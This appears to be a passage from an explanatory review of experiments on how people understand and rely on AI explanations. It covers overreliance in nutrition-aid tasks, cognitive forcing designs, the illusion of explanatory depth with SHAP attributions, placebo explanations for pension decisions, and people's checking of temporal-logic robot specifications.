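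In Vandierendonck's simulations, realistic trade-offs affected every combined score, but all the scores still detected real differences between conditions when easy and hard questions came in a random order, because people then could not settle into a different pace for each kind. Lage and colleagues mixed their rule sets in this way, so a change of pace is less likely to explain their results.

A drift-diffusion model goes further by estimating caution and ease of processing separately. It treats a choice between two answers as a gradual, noisy build-up of evidence that ends when the evidence reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. The drift rate *v* is the average speed of the build-up, so it is higher when the material is easier to process. The distance *a* between the boundaries represents caution, and a further term covers the time for things like pressing the key. In the simplest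 version, with the noise set to 1 and no bias towards either answer,

probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−av)), and average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2).

With caution *a* = 2 and drift rate *v* = 1, people are right 88% of the time and take 0.76 seconds to decide. Raising *a* to 3 increases accuracy to 95% but lengthens the decision to 1.36 seconds. Raising *v* to 1.5 instead gives the same accuracy and shortens the decision to 0.60 seconds. Researchers can therefore use people's times and errors to work out which of the two changed. For example, *A Diffusion Model Analysis of Magnitude Comparison in Children* describes earlier work that traced older adults' slowness, long attributed to slower thinking, to greater caution and slower movements.

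The two can also change together. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had people identify letters flashed on a screen, and told them in half of the trials that an AI system was adapting the task to them. There was no such system, but people responded slightly faster (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurately when they believed it was on. According to the model, they took in evidence faster but were a little more cautious, which partly hid the gain in speed. Each participant made 400 quick choices. The alien experiments had at most 18 questions per person, each with several steps of reasoning, so this kind of analysis would not suit them.

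### Response time as the primary measure

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses response time as its main measure, ahead of accuracy and ratings. The paper studies explanations of reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives its action in every situation.

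Participants saw a maze with the agent's position marked and predicted its next move from a decision tree, a diagram of branching yes-or-no questions. A complete tree always ended in an action, such as "up". A contrastive tree sometimes ended in "same as Alice". Alice was a player whose simple strategy participants had memorised (go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked). People often explain something by how it differs from what the listener already knows, which can shorten the explanation. The researchers tested small and large trees of both types.

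The researchers relied on response times because they had told participants to put accuracy first, as in the alien experiments, and so expected accuracy to be high and differences to appear mainly in time. Participants responded significantly faster with complete trees than with contrastive ones when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. The advantage narrowly missed significance when both were small. Participants took about as long with a small contrastive tree as with a large complete one. Forgetting Alice's strategy is unlikely to explain the slower responses with contrastive trees, since 98% of participants recalled it correctly when tested halfway through.

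Difficulty ratings and response times both favoured complete explanations, but not always for the same sizes of tree. People rated complete trees as significantly easier whenever those trees were small, including the case where the difference in response time was not significant. When both trees were large, the difference in response time was clearest, but the difference in ratings was not significant.

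The two types of tree came in separate blocks, so participants could have adopted a different pace for each. They are unlikely to have simply traded accuracy for speed, because in both cases where they were significantly faster with complete trees, they were also right more often (83% against 72%, and 90% against 80%). The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy, but each participant answered only one question per type of tree in each combination of sizes. With about 50 answers per type in each comparison, even a ten-point gap could be chance, and a real loss of accuracy could go undetected.

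## A nutrition aid for which ratings and prediction tests both misled

The maze experiments tested how well people could predict an AI agent's moves. But most people who use an AI system have their own decision to make, and being able to predict the system may not help them make it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined this with a nutrition aid in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They used the same food photographs and nearly the same explanations in a prediction task and a decision task, and asked participants for ratings in both.

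### The system and its explanations

Participants saw 24 plates of food, one at a time. For each plate, the system judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The system was a simulation, and the researchers set it to be wrong on 6 of the 24 plates, for an accuracy of 75%.

One kind of explanation showed photos of four other plates that the system treated as similar. The paper calls these explanations inductive because people have to draw their own conclusion from examples. The other kind listed the main ingredients that the system had recognised. The paper calls these deductive because people apply general rules (bacon is fatty, say) to the plate in front of them.

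Both kinds could expose a mistake. The system once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example photos of other dishes revealed the error. Another time, it listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

### Predicting the system and deciding with its help

In the prediction experiment, 183 online workers saw each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the system would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 online workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help. Everyone who received explanations saw example photos for half of the plates and ingredient lists for the other half.

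| | Example photos | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the system** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5* | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it* | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with its help** | | |
| Correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the system was wrong* | 63% | 48% |
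| Trust, from 1 to 5* | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it* | 37% | 63% |

*Statistically significant difference, though only just for preference in the decision experiment.

People who made decisions preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more and mostly found them more helpful, but they caught more of the system's errors with the example photos. An evaluator who chose between the two by asking users would have picked the ingredient lists.

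Average accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. The system was right three quarters of the time, so people's overall accuracy was about 74% with photos (0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63%) and 73% with lists (0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48%). The gap between 63% and 48% appears only when the evaluator separates the system's errors from its correct answers.

People who saw explanations felt they understood the system better than people who saw only recommendations, and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%), so not every rating misled. Participants' ratings of how well they understood each recommendation did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. The misleading ratings were of trust, preference and helpfulness, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using those ratings as substitutes for performance than against using self-rated understanding.

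The prediction test was objective, but its results did not suggest that the photos would help people catch errors. It had more participants than the decision experiment, so a difference of 15 points would probably have shown up. However, participants knew the true fat content, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the true answer would have been right about 75% of the time. The actual participants averaged 64%. Because people could do better by ignoring the explanations, the test was a poor way to compare them, and a better prediction test might have found a difference between the two.

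Oddly, most people in the prediction experiment chose the right version, the one with photos, when the researchers asked which system they would rather use to judge fat content. People who had actually used the system for that task chose the lists. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

### Why the tasks gave different results

Buçinca and colleagues explain the difference by mental effort. People predicting the system's decision must study its explanations because they have little other information, while people judging a plate themselves can look at the food and the recommendation and skip the explanation. Participants in the prediction experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding than the photos. The researchers suspect that people in the decision experiment avoided this effort by accepting the recommendation, and perhaps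 took the more demanding explanations as a sign of a more competent system.

A third study gave this account some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the photos and ten found them easier to understand, a result closer to the prediction experiment than to the decision experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people pay attention to them. But if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur about 23% of the time, and graduate students may differ from online workers. The researchers also observed participants agreeing with wrong recommendations more often when they saw photos, the reverse of the result in the decision experiment.

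None of the three studies measured how long people looked at the explanations, so the role of attention is an inference. The tasks also differed in other ways, since only the prediction task displayed the true fat content and only the decision task showed the system's conclusion.

Other experiments support the more general idea that people weigh the effort of checking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the system's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that changing the effort or benefit of engaging with explanations could lead to fewer errors. People may therefore read explanations while making decisions if reading is quick or the decision matters enough.

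Paying attention to the explanation is not always enough, though. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula and others only its output, and the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. People predicted the model's estimates best when they saw the formula with two facts. But they did not follow its advice more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

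In the first experiment, participants predicted the model's output for each apartment just before giving their own estimate, so they had good reason to study the formula. The researchers suspect that the formula overwhelmed people and made them overlook the apartment's unusual features. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Studying an explanation can apparently leave people with less attention for the case they have to judge.

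Forward simulation still has a role despite these results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the ability to predict a system's decisions a minimal requirement, which an explanation can meet without improving anyone's decisions.

### Making people think before they accept advice

If people pass over explanations to save effort, a design that makes them think might help. Medicine has long used such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, including checklists and requirements that doctors explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions with 199 online workers on a new nutrition task. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. The system was again a simulation that was right 75% of the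 time.

In one forcing design, people decided alone before they saw the system's advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two simple designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately. One of the simple designs also warned people when the system was uncertain. Some participants answered without any help.

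The forcing designs reduced overreliance. When the system picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it in 48% of their answers, compared with 64% with the simple designs. The share of correct answers on these questions rose from 8% to 27%. But people without the system got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm that wrong advice caused.

Overall performance did not improve. People found the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious its errors are.

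According to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the detailed results are weaker. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the simple designs, but not significantly lower on average for trust (3.72 against 3.91) or preference (3.62 against 3.78). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. This may be because some people are more trusting than others and so follow bad advice more often, whatever design they use.

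The trade-off was clearer for people who said they enjoy demanding mental work. They trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones, and their overreliance fell from 77% to 57%. The other half rated the two types of design about equally, and their overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant.

### Measuring overreliance

To measure overreliance, an evaluator needs cases in which the system is known to be wrong:

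overreliance = wrong recommendations that people followed / wrong recommendations that people saw.

In the fat-content task, people could only answer yes or no, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produced the right answer. Correct decisions on 63% and 48% of the questions with wrong recommendations therefore mean overreliance of 37% and 52%. In the ingredient task, people could also reject wrong advice and make a mistake of their own, so low overreliance alone did not show good judgement. With the simple designs, people who enjoyed demanding mental work less had much lower overreliance than the others (50% against 77%), but they found the right ingredient about as rarely (9% against 8%) because they more often chose a different wrong one.

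A person who rejects all advice has no overreliance, so evaluators also need to measure underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. A single rate of agreement with the system would mix the two. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the system more often, largely when it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change.

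The comparison with people who had no help is among the most useful parts of the 2021 experiment because it shows what people would have done without the system. If half of the unaided group make the same mistake as the system, some of what looks like overreliance in the aided group is people making a mistake they would have made anyway.

### Contrary and supporting results

Example-based explanations also did well in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). The 26 participants predicted incomes and identified professions from short biographies. Their accuracy was about 71% on both tasks with examples, compared with 61% and 64% with feature attributions. Preferences were almost evenly split, and of the 11 people who preferred feature attributions, 7 did better with examples. The sample was small, and everyone thought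 aloud, which may have changed how they used the explanations.

Chen and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which Wang and Yin found no such advantage for examples. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the system had classified correctly, whereas Chen and colleagues included some it had got wrong. People who saw two misclassified examples took them as a warning not to trust the new prediction. The benefit may therefore depend more on what the examples reveal about the system's errors than on simply showing examples.

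Results on forcing designs are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting text. But *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people made decisions about violence risk in psychiatry. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), forcing did not offset the harm from the AI's errors when people wrote answers based on a document.

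Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Overreliance was lowest among people who had to look for the plan's hidden assumptions, but it was significantly lower only than among those who had to imagine a step changing, not those who did neither exercise. People rated a combination of the two exercises most helpful, though it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Looking for assumptions was rated the least mentally demanding, so more effort did not mean better results. Its advantage is uncertain, because an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants ranked it last for accuracy.

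De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most of this research covers a single session. People might get used to a 30-second wait, or learn over several weeks which mistakes a system tends to make.

### Good decisions without understanding

The nutrition experiments used simulated systems, one subject area and online workers who faced no penalty for misjudging a plate of food. A dietitian responsible for a patient might read the explanations more carefully, although Buçinca and colleagues note that even experts use mental shortcuts when making critical decisions.

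A more basic limit is that the decision task measures how well a person and a system perform together. Someone who accepted every recommendation in the fat-content task would have scored 75%, slightly more than the 74% scored by people with explanations. Someone who knew a lot about food could have caught the system's errors without learning anything about how it worked. Recent results need the same caution. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but warns that this does not show that people could tell good advice from bad.

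Explanations can improve decisions by hinting at the answer. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 1,277 people judge whether a person or an AI system had written a text. People were right about 50% of the time without explanations. They were right no more than about 55% of the time with explanations from a language model trained on people's preferences, and 64% of the time with those from a model trained to improve people's decisions. This is good evidence that preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help. But when an AI system had written the text, 81% of the decision-trained model's explanations pointed to features that readers tend to associate with AI writing, compared with fewer than 40% for the other models. Readers could use these cues to get the right answer without understanding why the cues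 were reliable.

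## Explanations that people rate highly but learn little from

People sometimes benefit from an explanation without understanding it, as the readers who relied on cues to AI writing did. They can also feel that they understand an explanation that has taught them very little. Psychologists studied this feeling with household objects long before anyone studied it in users of AI systems.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

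In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated all 48 items. For each of four items, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how it works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding of these four items lower when asked again. In two of the original studies, the fall was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49).

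Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that it is more than general overconfidence. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely causes. People overestimate how well they remember what they have seen. They mistake being able to name an object's main parts for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, so they can't check their knowledge as easily as they can when naming a capital city. They also seldom practise explaining things. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that people may count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system as their own knowledge.

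*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that "How does this work?" often means "How do I use it?", which complicates the interpretation of people's ratings. Someone who rates their understanding of a zip 6 out of 7 because they can do one up has accurately answered a different question. The training in how to use the scale should have reduced such misreadings but may not have removed them.

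People's ratings of their own understanding can also fall for reasons unrelated to the thing explained. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had some people explain how a device works and others copy out a description of a room. Ratings fell in both groups, but about half as much after copying. Explaining a zip also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood helicopters. To measure how much of a fall comes from explaining, researchers therefore need a control group that rates its understanding twice without explaining anything.

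### What a Shapley value is

Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read feature attributions based on Shapley values, which come from game theory.

Suppose a model predicts the risk that a borrower will default. It predicts a 30% risk for a typical applicant, who has no missed payments, a salaried job and a home in town. It predicts a 62% risk for another applicant, who has missed a payment, is self-employed and lives in the country. The Shapley values divide the 32-point difference among the three features.

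A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the risk when the typical applicant is turned into the other one by changing one feature at a time, in every possible order. The missed payment always adds 20 points. Self-employment adds nothing in town but 12 points in the country, and living in the country adds 12 points only for the self-employed, so whichever of these two features changes second gets all 12 points. Self-employment comes after the country home in three of the six possible orders, so its average contribution is (3 × 12 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 6. The Shapley values are therefore 20 for the missed payment, 6 for self-employment and 6 for living in the country, which add up to 32.

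For a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

S is a set of features other than feature *i*, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction after changing only those features. The sum runs over every possible set S. The weight w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before feature *i*.

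The method divides the whole difference fairly among the features, but the result does not show how they interact. A reader who sees "+6" beside "self-employed" may conclude that self-employment always adds 6 points. That does not follow from the explanation, and in this example self-employment adds either 0 or 12 points to a person's risk, never 6.

### Rating, testing and rating again

Chromik and colleagues used SHAP, a popular program for computing such values, to explain a model that predicted default risk from seven facts about each borrower. The model combined 100 decision trees, too many for a person to follow. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Facts that raised the predicted risk were shaded red, and facts that lowered it were shaded blue. Having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the starting value of 32%, the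 default rate in the data. Participants could also load new requests or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

Forty people recruited through a university took part by video call with a researcher, and 107 others, nearly all with degrees, took part online alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others, and 7 meant knowing the size of each effect and how features interact.

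| Average rating after each stage | With a researcher | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight test questions were forward simulation, in which participants chose which of five ranges, such as 0–20%, contained the model's prediction. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. On average, people who worked with a researcher got 2.85 questions right and people who took part online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

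The explanations significantly raised the online group's ratings, but people then scored less than one question above chance on the test. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so the study can't show how much of this small advantage came from the explanations.

In the online group, ratings changed significantly only after people saw their test results, not after they wrote about the model or took the test. The final average was lower than the one from before they had seen any explanations. The group with a researcher had already lowered its ratings after the writing stage. These participants spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 online, and Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to make the effort.

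The study had no control group that only rated twice. However, the online group's ratings fell by 1.11 points (about 0.8 standard deviations) between exploring the explanations and seeing the results. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, copying out a text lowered ratings by only about 0.1, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

A better objection is that the final ratings may have been too low. The test gave no credit for near misses. Across all the questions, people's answers were on average 1.07 ranges away from the right one in sessions with a researcher and 1.22 online, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Participants learned how many of the eight predictions they had got right, but anyone who didn't know that guessing yields fewer than two would probably be disappointed with four. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they had got five right.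 Some of the fall in ratings may therefore reflect the difficulty of the test rather than participants realising how little they understood.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, found a smaller fall of the same kind. They ran 19 studies with 950 people on four methods of explaining how an AI system classifies images. Two of the methods produced heatmaps, and the other two matched parts of the image to parts of earlier images. In the main task, people saw four possible classifications of a picture, each with its explanation but without its name, and chose the one they thought was correct. When the system had classified a picture of a bird correctly, people were right 34% to 71% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 25% for guessing. When the system was wrong, people who saw heatmaps did little better than chance.

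Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 out of 5 on average after reading about it and 3.8 after the task. The average fell to 3.5 after they saw their results. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

The fall was statistically significant but small, and the higher ratings were not necessarily wrong. People rated how well they understood the *method*, and someone can know how a heatmap works without being able to tell from it whether the system has made a mistake. With a method that used a decision tree, people chose the right bird only 34% of the time, although they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. If they had the simple tree in mind when they rated their understanding, a high rating was fair.

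### An empty explanation as a control

A fall in ratings shows that people changed their minds, but not what the first rating measured. A more direct check is to give some people a useful explanation and others a placebic one, which contains no useful information. Pičulin and colleagues criticise the absence of this kind of control. The idea goes back to 1978, when the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people will grant a small favour even when the reason given for it contains no information.

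Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tried this with decisions about Social Security, the US state pension. Americans can start claiming it at any age from 62 to 70. Waiting increases the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to receive it. The 189 online participants tried to choose the best claiming age for invented people, given each person's marital status, current age, lifespan and basic pension amount. The researchers took the correct answers from a public calculator.

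Everyone first practised on ten cases and saw the best ages to claim after each one. A third of the participants saw nothing more. Another third also read a placebic explanation from an "AI agent". For a single person with a long life ahead, the explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the most money in the long run, which restated the answer on the screen. The last group read what the paper calls an actionable explanation: this person has a long lifespan, so they should claim later to increase their monthly payments. Participants could apply this rule to the next case.

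The ten test cases came without explanations. The actionable group's answers were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for people who had seen no explanations. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant, at about 0.6 standard deviations, while the difference between the actionable group and the group without explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073). Participants also earned a bonus that shrank by a quarter for each year of error, and on this measure the actionable group did significantly better than both other groups. The placebic explanations had no detectable benefit.

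After the test, participants rated three things on a scale from 1 to 7. The group without explanations rated only the practice section. The table compares the two groups with explanations and shows how closely each rating followed individual test performance.

| Rating | Actionable compared with placebic | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | Equal to within half a point | −0.07 |
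| Satisfaction with the practice section | No significant difference | −0.39* |
| How much the explanations helped | No significant difference | −0.32* |

*Statistically significant. A negative correlation means that people with smaller errors gave higher ratings.

The first row is the strongest result. Shymanski and colleagues used an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference would not have proved that the two groups were equally satisfied. The test checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen limit, here half a point. Satisfaction with the agent narrowly passed (p = 0.048). The other two ratings did not, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of explanation differed on them.

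The argument against satisfaction ratings resembles a placebo comparison in medicine. If patients report feeling equally well after taking a sugar pill and after taking a drug that lowers blood pressure, their reports may be sincere and useful, but they don't measure blood pressure. Similarly, if people are equally satisfied with an explanation that taught them something and one that didn't, their satisfaction doesn't measure what the explanation taught. The argument requires separate evidence that one explanation taught more, which the test scores provide here.

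This conclusion applies only to satisfaction with the agent. Two of the three statements in that rating were about enjoying the agent or working with it, so it is unsurprising that the answers had little to do with learning. Ratings of how much the explanations helped are closer to a measure of perceived understanding, and they were 0.30 standard deviations higher for the actionable explanations. With 63 people in each group, a study would detect a real difference of that size less than half the time. A larger experiment might therefore find that people can tell a useful explanation from an empty one when asked how much it helped rather than how much they enjoyed it.

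Earlier placebo comparisons reviewed by Shymanski and colleagues also gave different results for different ratings. In Eiband and colleagues' study of a system that recommended healthy choices, placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones did. But Nourani and colleagues found that people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps.

The choice of placebo also matters. Shymanski and colleagues used placebo explanations that mostly restated known facts, and people might more easily recognise a tautology or an irrelevant remark as uninformative. The researchers advise against using false or random explanations as the baseline because these can mislead people. An explanation that taught people nothing could then outperform the baseline only because the baseline made their understanding worse.

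### Two defences of ratings

Defenders of satisfaction ratings can reply that nobody designed them to measure learning. People may value being given reasons at all, and developers have good grounds to care about satisfaction because users who don't enjoy a product may stop using it. This justifies asking about satisfaction, but not using it to show that an explanation works, which Shymanski and colleagues say is common. Experts' ratings may also be more informative. The participants in the pension study were novices, and a financial adviser might have noticed at once that the placebic text only repeated the answer.

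Another defence of ratings is that they become more accurate once people have taken a test. The evidence supports this when people also see their results. In the online study by Chromik and colleagues and in HIVE, doing the task did not lower ratings, but seeing the results did. In the pension study, participants saw their error after each test answer, and those who did better on the test later rated the practice section and the explanations' helpfulness more highly.

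A rating that people give after seeing their score may mostly reflect the score, which the evaluator already has. It also can't isolate the effect of the explanation. People who did well on the pension test couldn't know how they would have done without the explanations, so they may have credited the agent with what they worked out from the correct answers. Evaluators have to compare people who received explanations with people who didn't to find out what the explanations contributed.

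Alternating ratings with tests may still be useful to participants. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 85% of those who worked with a researcher and 69% of those online agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding.

### Two ways of explaining a cancer risk

Evaluators more often choose between two serious explanations than between a useful one and an empty one. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, using both objective and self-reported measures of understanding. Both methods were used to explain QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from facts such as age, smoking and symptoms.

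Occlusion-1 resets one feature to its typical value, keeps the others fixed and measures how much the prediction changes. In the loan example, removing the missed payment lowers the risk from 62% to 42%, so that feature gets 20 points. Replacing self-employment with a salaried job lowers it to 50%, as does moving the applicant to town, so these features get 12 points each. Each figure is easy to understand as the effect of changing one feature, but together they add up to 44 points when the risk rose by only 32, because the method counts the joint effect of self-employment and living in the country twice.

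The overlap can be much larger in practice. For one invented patient with a cancer risk of 31.9%, Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 points to difficulty swallowing and 28.7 to age. The attributions for the five features that raised her risk add up to about 111 points, so a reader who took them as shares of the risk would badly misread them.

The researchers showed SHAP explanations as bar charts and Occlusion-1 explanations either as bar charts or as short sentences. They did not put SHAP into words because they could not find a simple and faithful wording. Each participant saw SHAP and one version of Occlusion-1, with two patients for each. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10, then chose which of four descriptions correctly stated what its percentages meant.

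| Average rated understanding | General public (94 people) | Medical students (69 people) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1, sentences | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Both groups rated Occlusion-1 as significantly easier to understand than SHAP when the researchers combined the ratings for its two versions, but when they compared each version with SHAP separately, only the sentence version had a significant advantage. The preference may therefore have been largely for sentences over charts. An evaluator who compared SHAP charts with Occlusion-1 sentences could have mistaken it for a preference for the simpler method.

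Test performance did not differ significantly between the methods in either group. This does not show that the ratings were wrong, because the margins of error were wide enough to include a substantial advantage for Occlusion-1. The odds of a correct answer were 1.14 times as high with Occlusion-1 among the public and 1.27 times as high among the students. The test may also have been too hard to reveal an advantage. The estimated odds correspond to between 24% and 39% correct answers, when guessing would give 25%, and only the students reading Occlusion-1 did reliably better than guessing.

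Participants did much better on an easier question, included as an attention check, about which feature was most important according to the explanation. Among the public, 72% answered correctly for at least three of their four patients, as did 86% of the students. Most people could therefore find the main reason for a prediction without knowing what the percentage beside it meant. Participants rated only how well they understood the explanation, so a middling score of 6 could reasonably have reflected both what they understood and what they didn't.

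## Checking robot plans written in temporal logic

The readers of the cancer-risk charts had trouble working out what a percentage meant. Rules in formal logic should not cause that trouble, because each expression has exactly one meaning. Many researchers in robotics and AI therefore claim that people can read such rules to check what an autonomous system will do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this claim in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*.

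Engineers call a set of such rules a formal specification. They have long given specifications to programs called model checkers, which can prove whether a system is able to complete a task. Using the same specifications to explain a system to people is a newer idea. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse specifications having a precise meaning with people being able to understand them.

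### What a formula allows

The experiment used signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities such as speed or distance may change over time. The operator G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment of a stated period, and F ("finally") means that it holds at one moment or more. Suppose a robot has 30 steps to reach a flag and loses if it comes within one square of an opponent. Its specification might be

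G[0,30](distance to nearest opponent > 1) ∧ F[0,30](robot is at the flag).

The symbol ∧ means "and". The whole formula means that the robot stays more than one square from every opponent between steps 0 and 30 and reaches the flag at some point in that time.

To validate a specification, a person has to decide whether following it guarantees the goal. If P is the set of plans that obey the specification and W is the set of plans that win, the specification is valid when

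P ≠ ∅ and P ⊆ W,

meaning that at least one plan obeys the rules and every plan that obeys them wins. The formula above is valid if the robot has a safe route to the flag. If its first period were [0,20], the robot could obey it and still lose by touching an opponent at step 25. If an opponent who never moves stood next to the flag, no plan could satisfy both halves.

A person can translate all of these versions into English correctly and still overlook the problem. They also can't check every plan, because a robot that can stay put or move in four directions has 5³⁰ (about 10²¹) possible sequences of moves over 30 steps. Instead, they have to look for a plan that obeys the rules but loses.

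### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of public volunteers and others by writing to research groups in formal methods, the field that develops such specifications and proofs. Participants learned the notation and the rules of a grid-based capture-the-flag game, then answered practice questions with feedback. In the game, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved.

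Each participant then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's plans. Participants chose one of three answers: the specification was valid, no plan could obey it, or a plan could obey it and lose. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. They earned 5 dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performer received another 25 dollars.

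The specifications appeared in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second was text that replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented nested parts. The third was a decision tree, a format many AI researchers regard as easy to interpret.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20%. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so they did learn something from the specifications. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time without reading the specifications would have scored about 50%. Participants did no better than that on average, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

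Participants approved specifications too readily. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly (d = 0.82) and misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly approving a specification is the dangerous kind of error in a safety check, which is meant to find the failures that the specification allows.

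The scoring may have made performance on faulty specifications look somewhat worse than it was. It counted an answer as wrong if the participant noticed a fault but chose the wrong reason, such as "no plan could obey it" instead of "a plan could obey it and lose", although in practice either answer would have stopped the robot.

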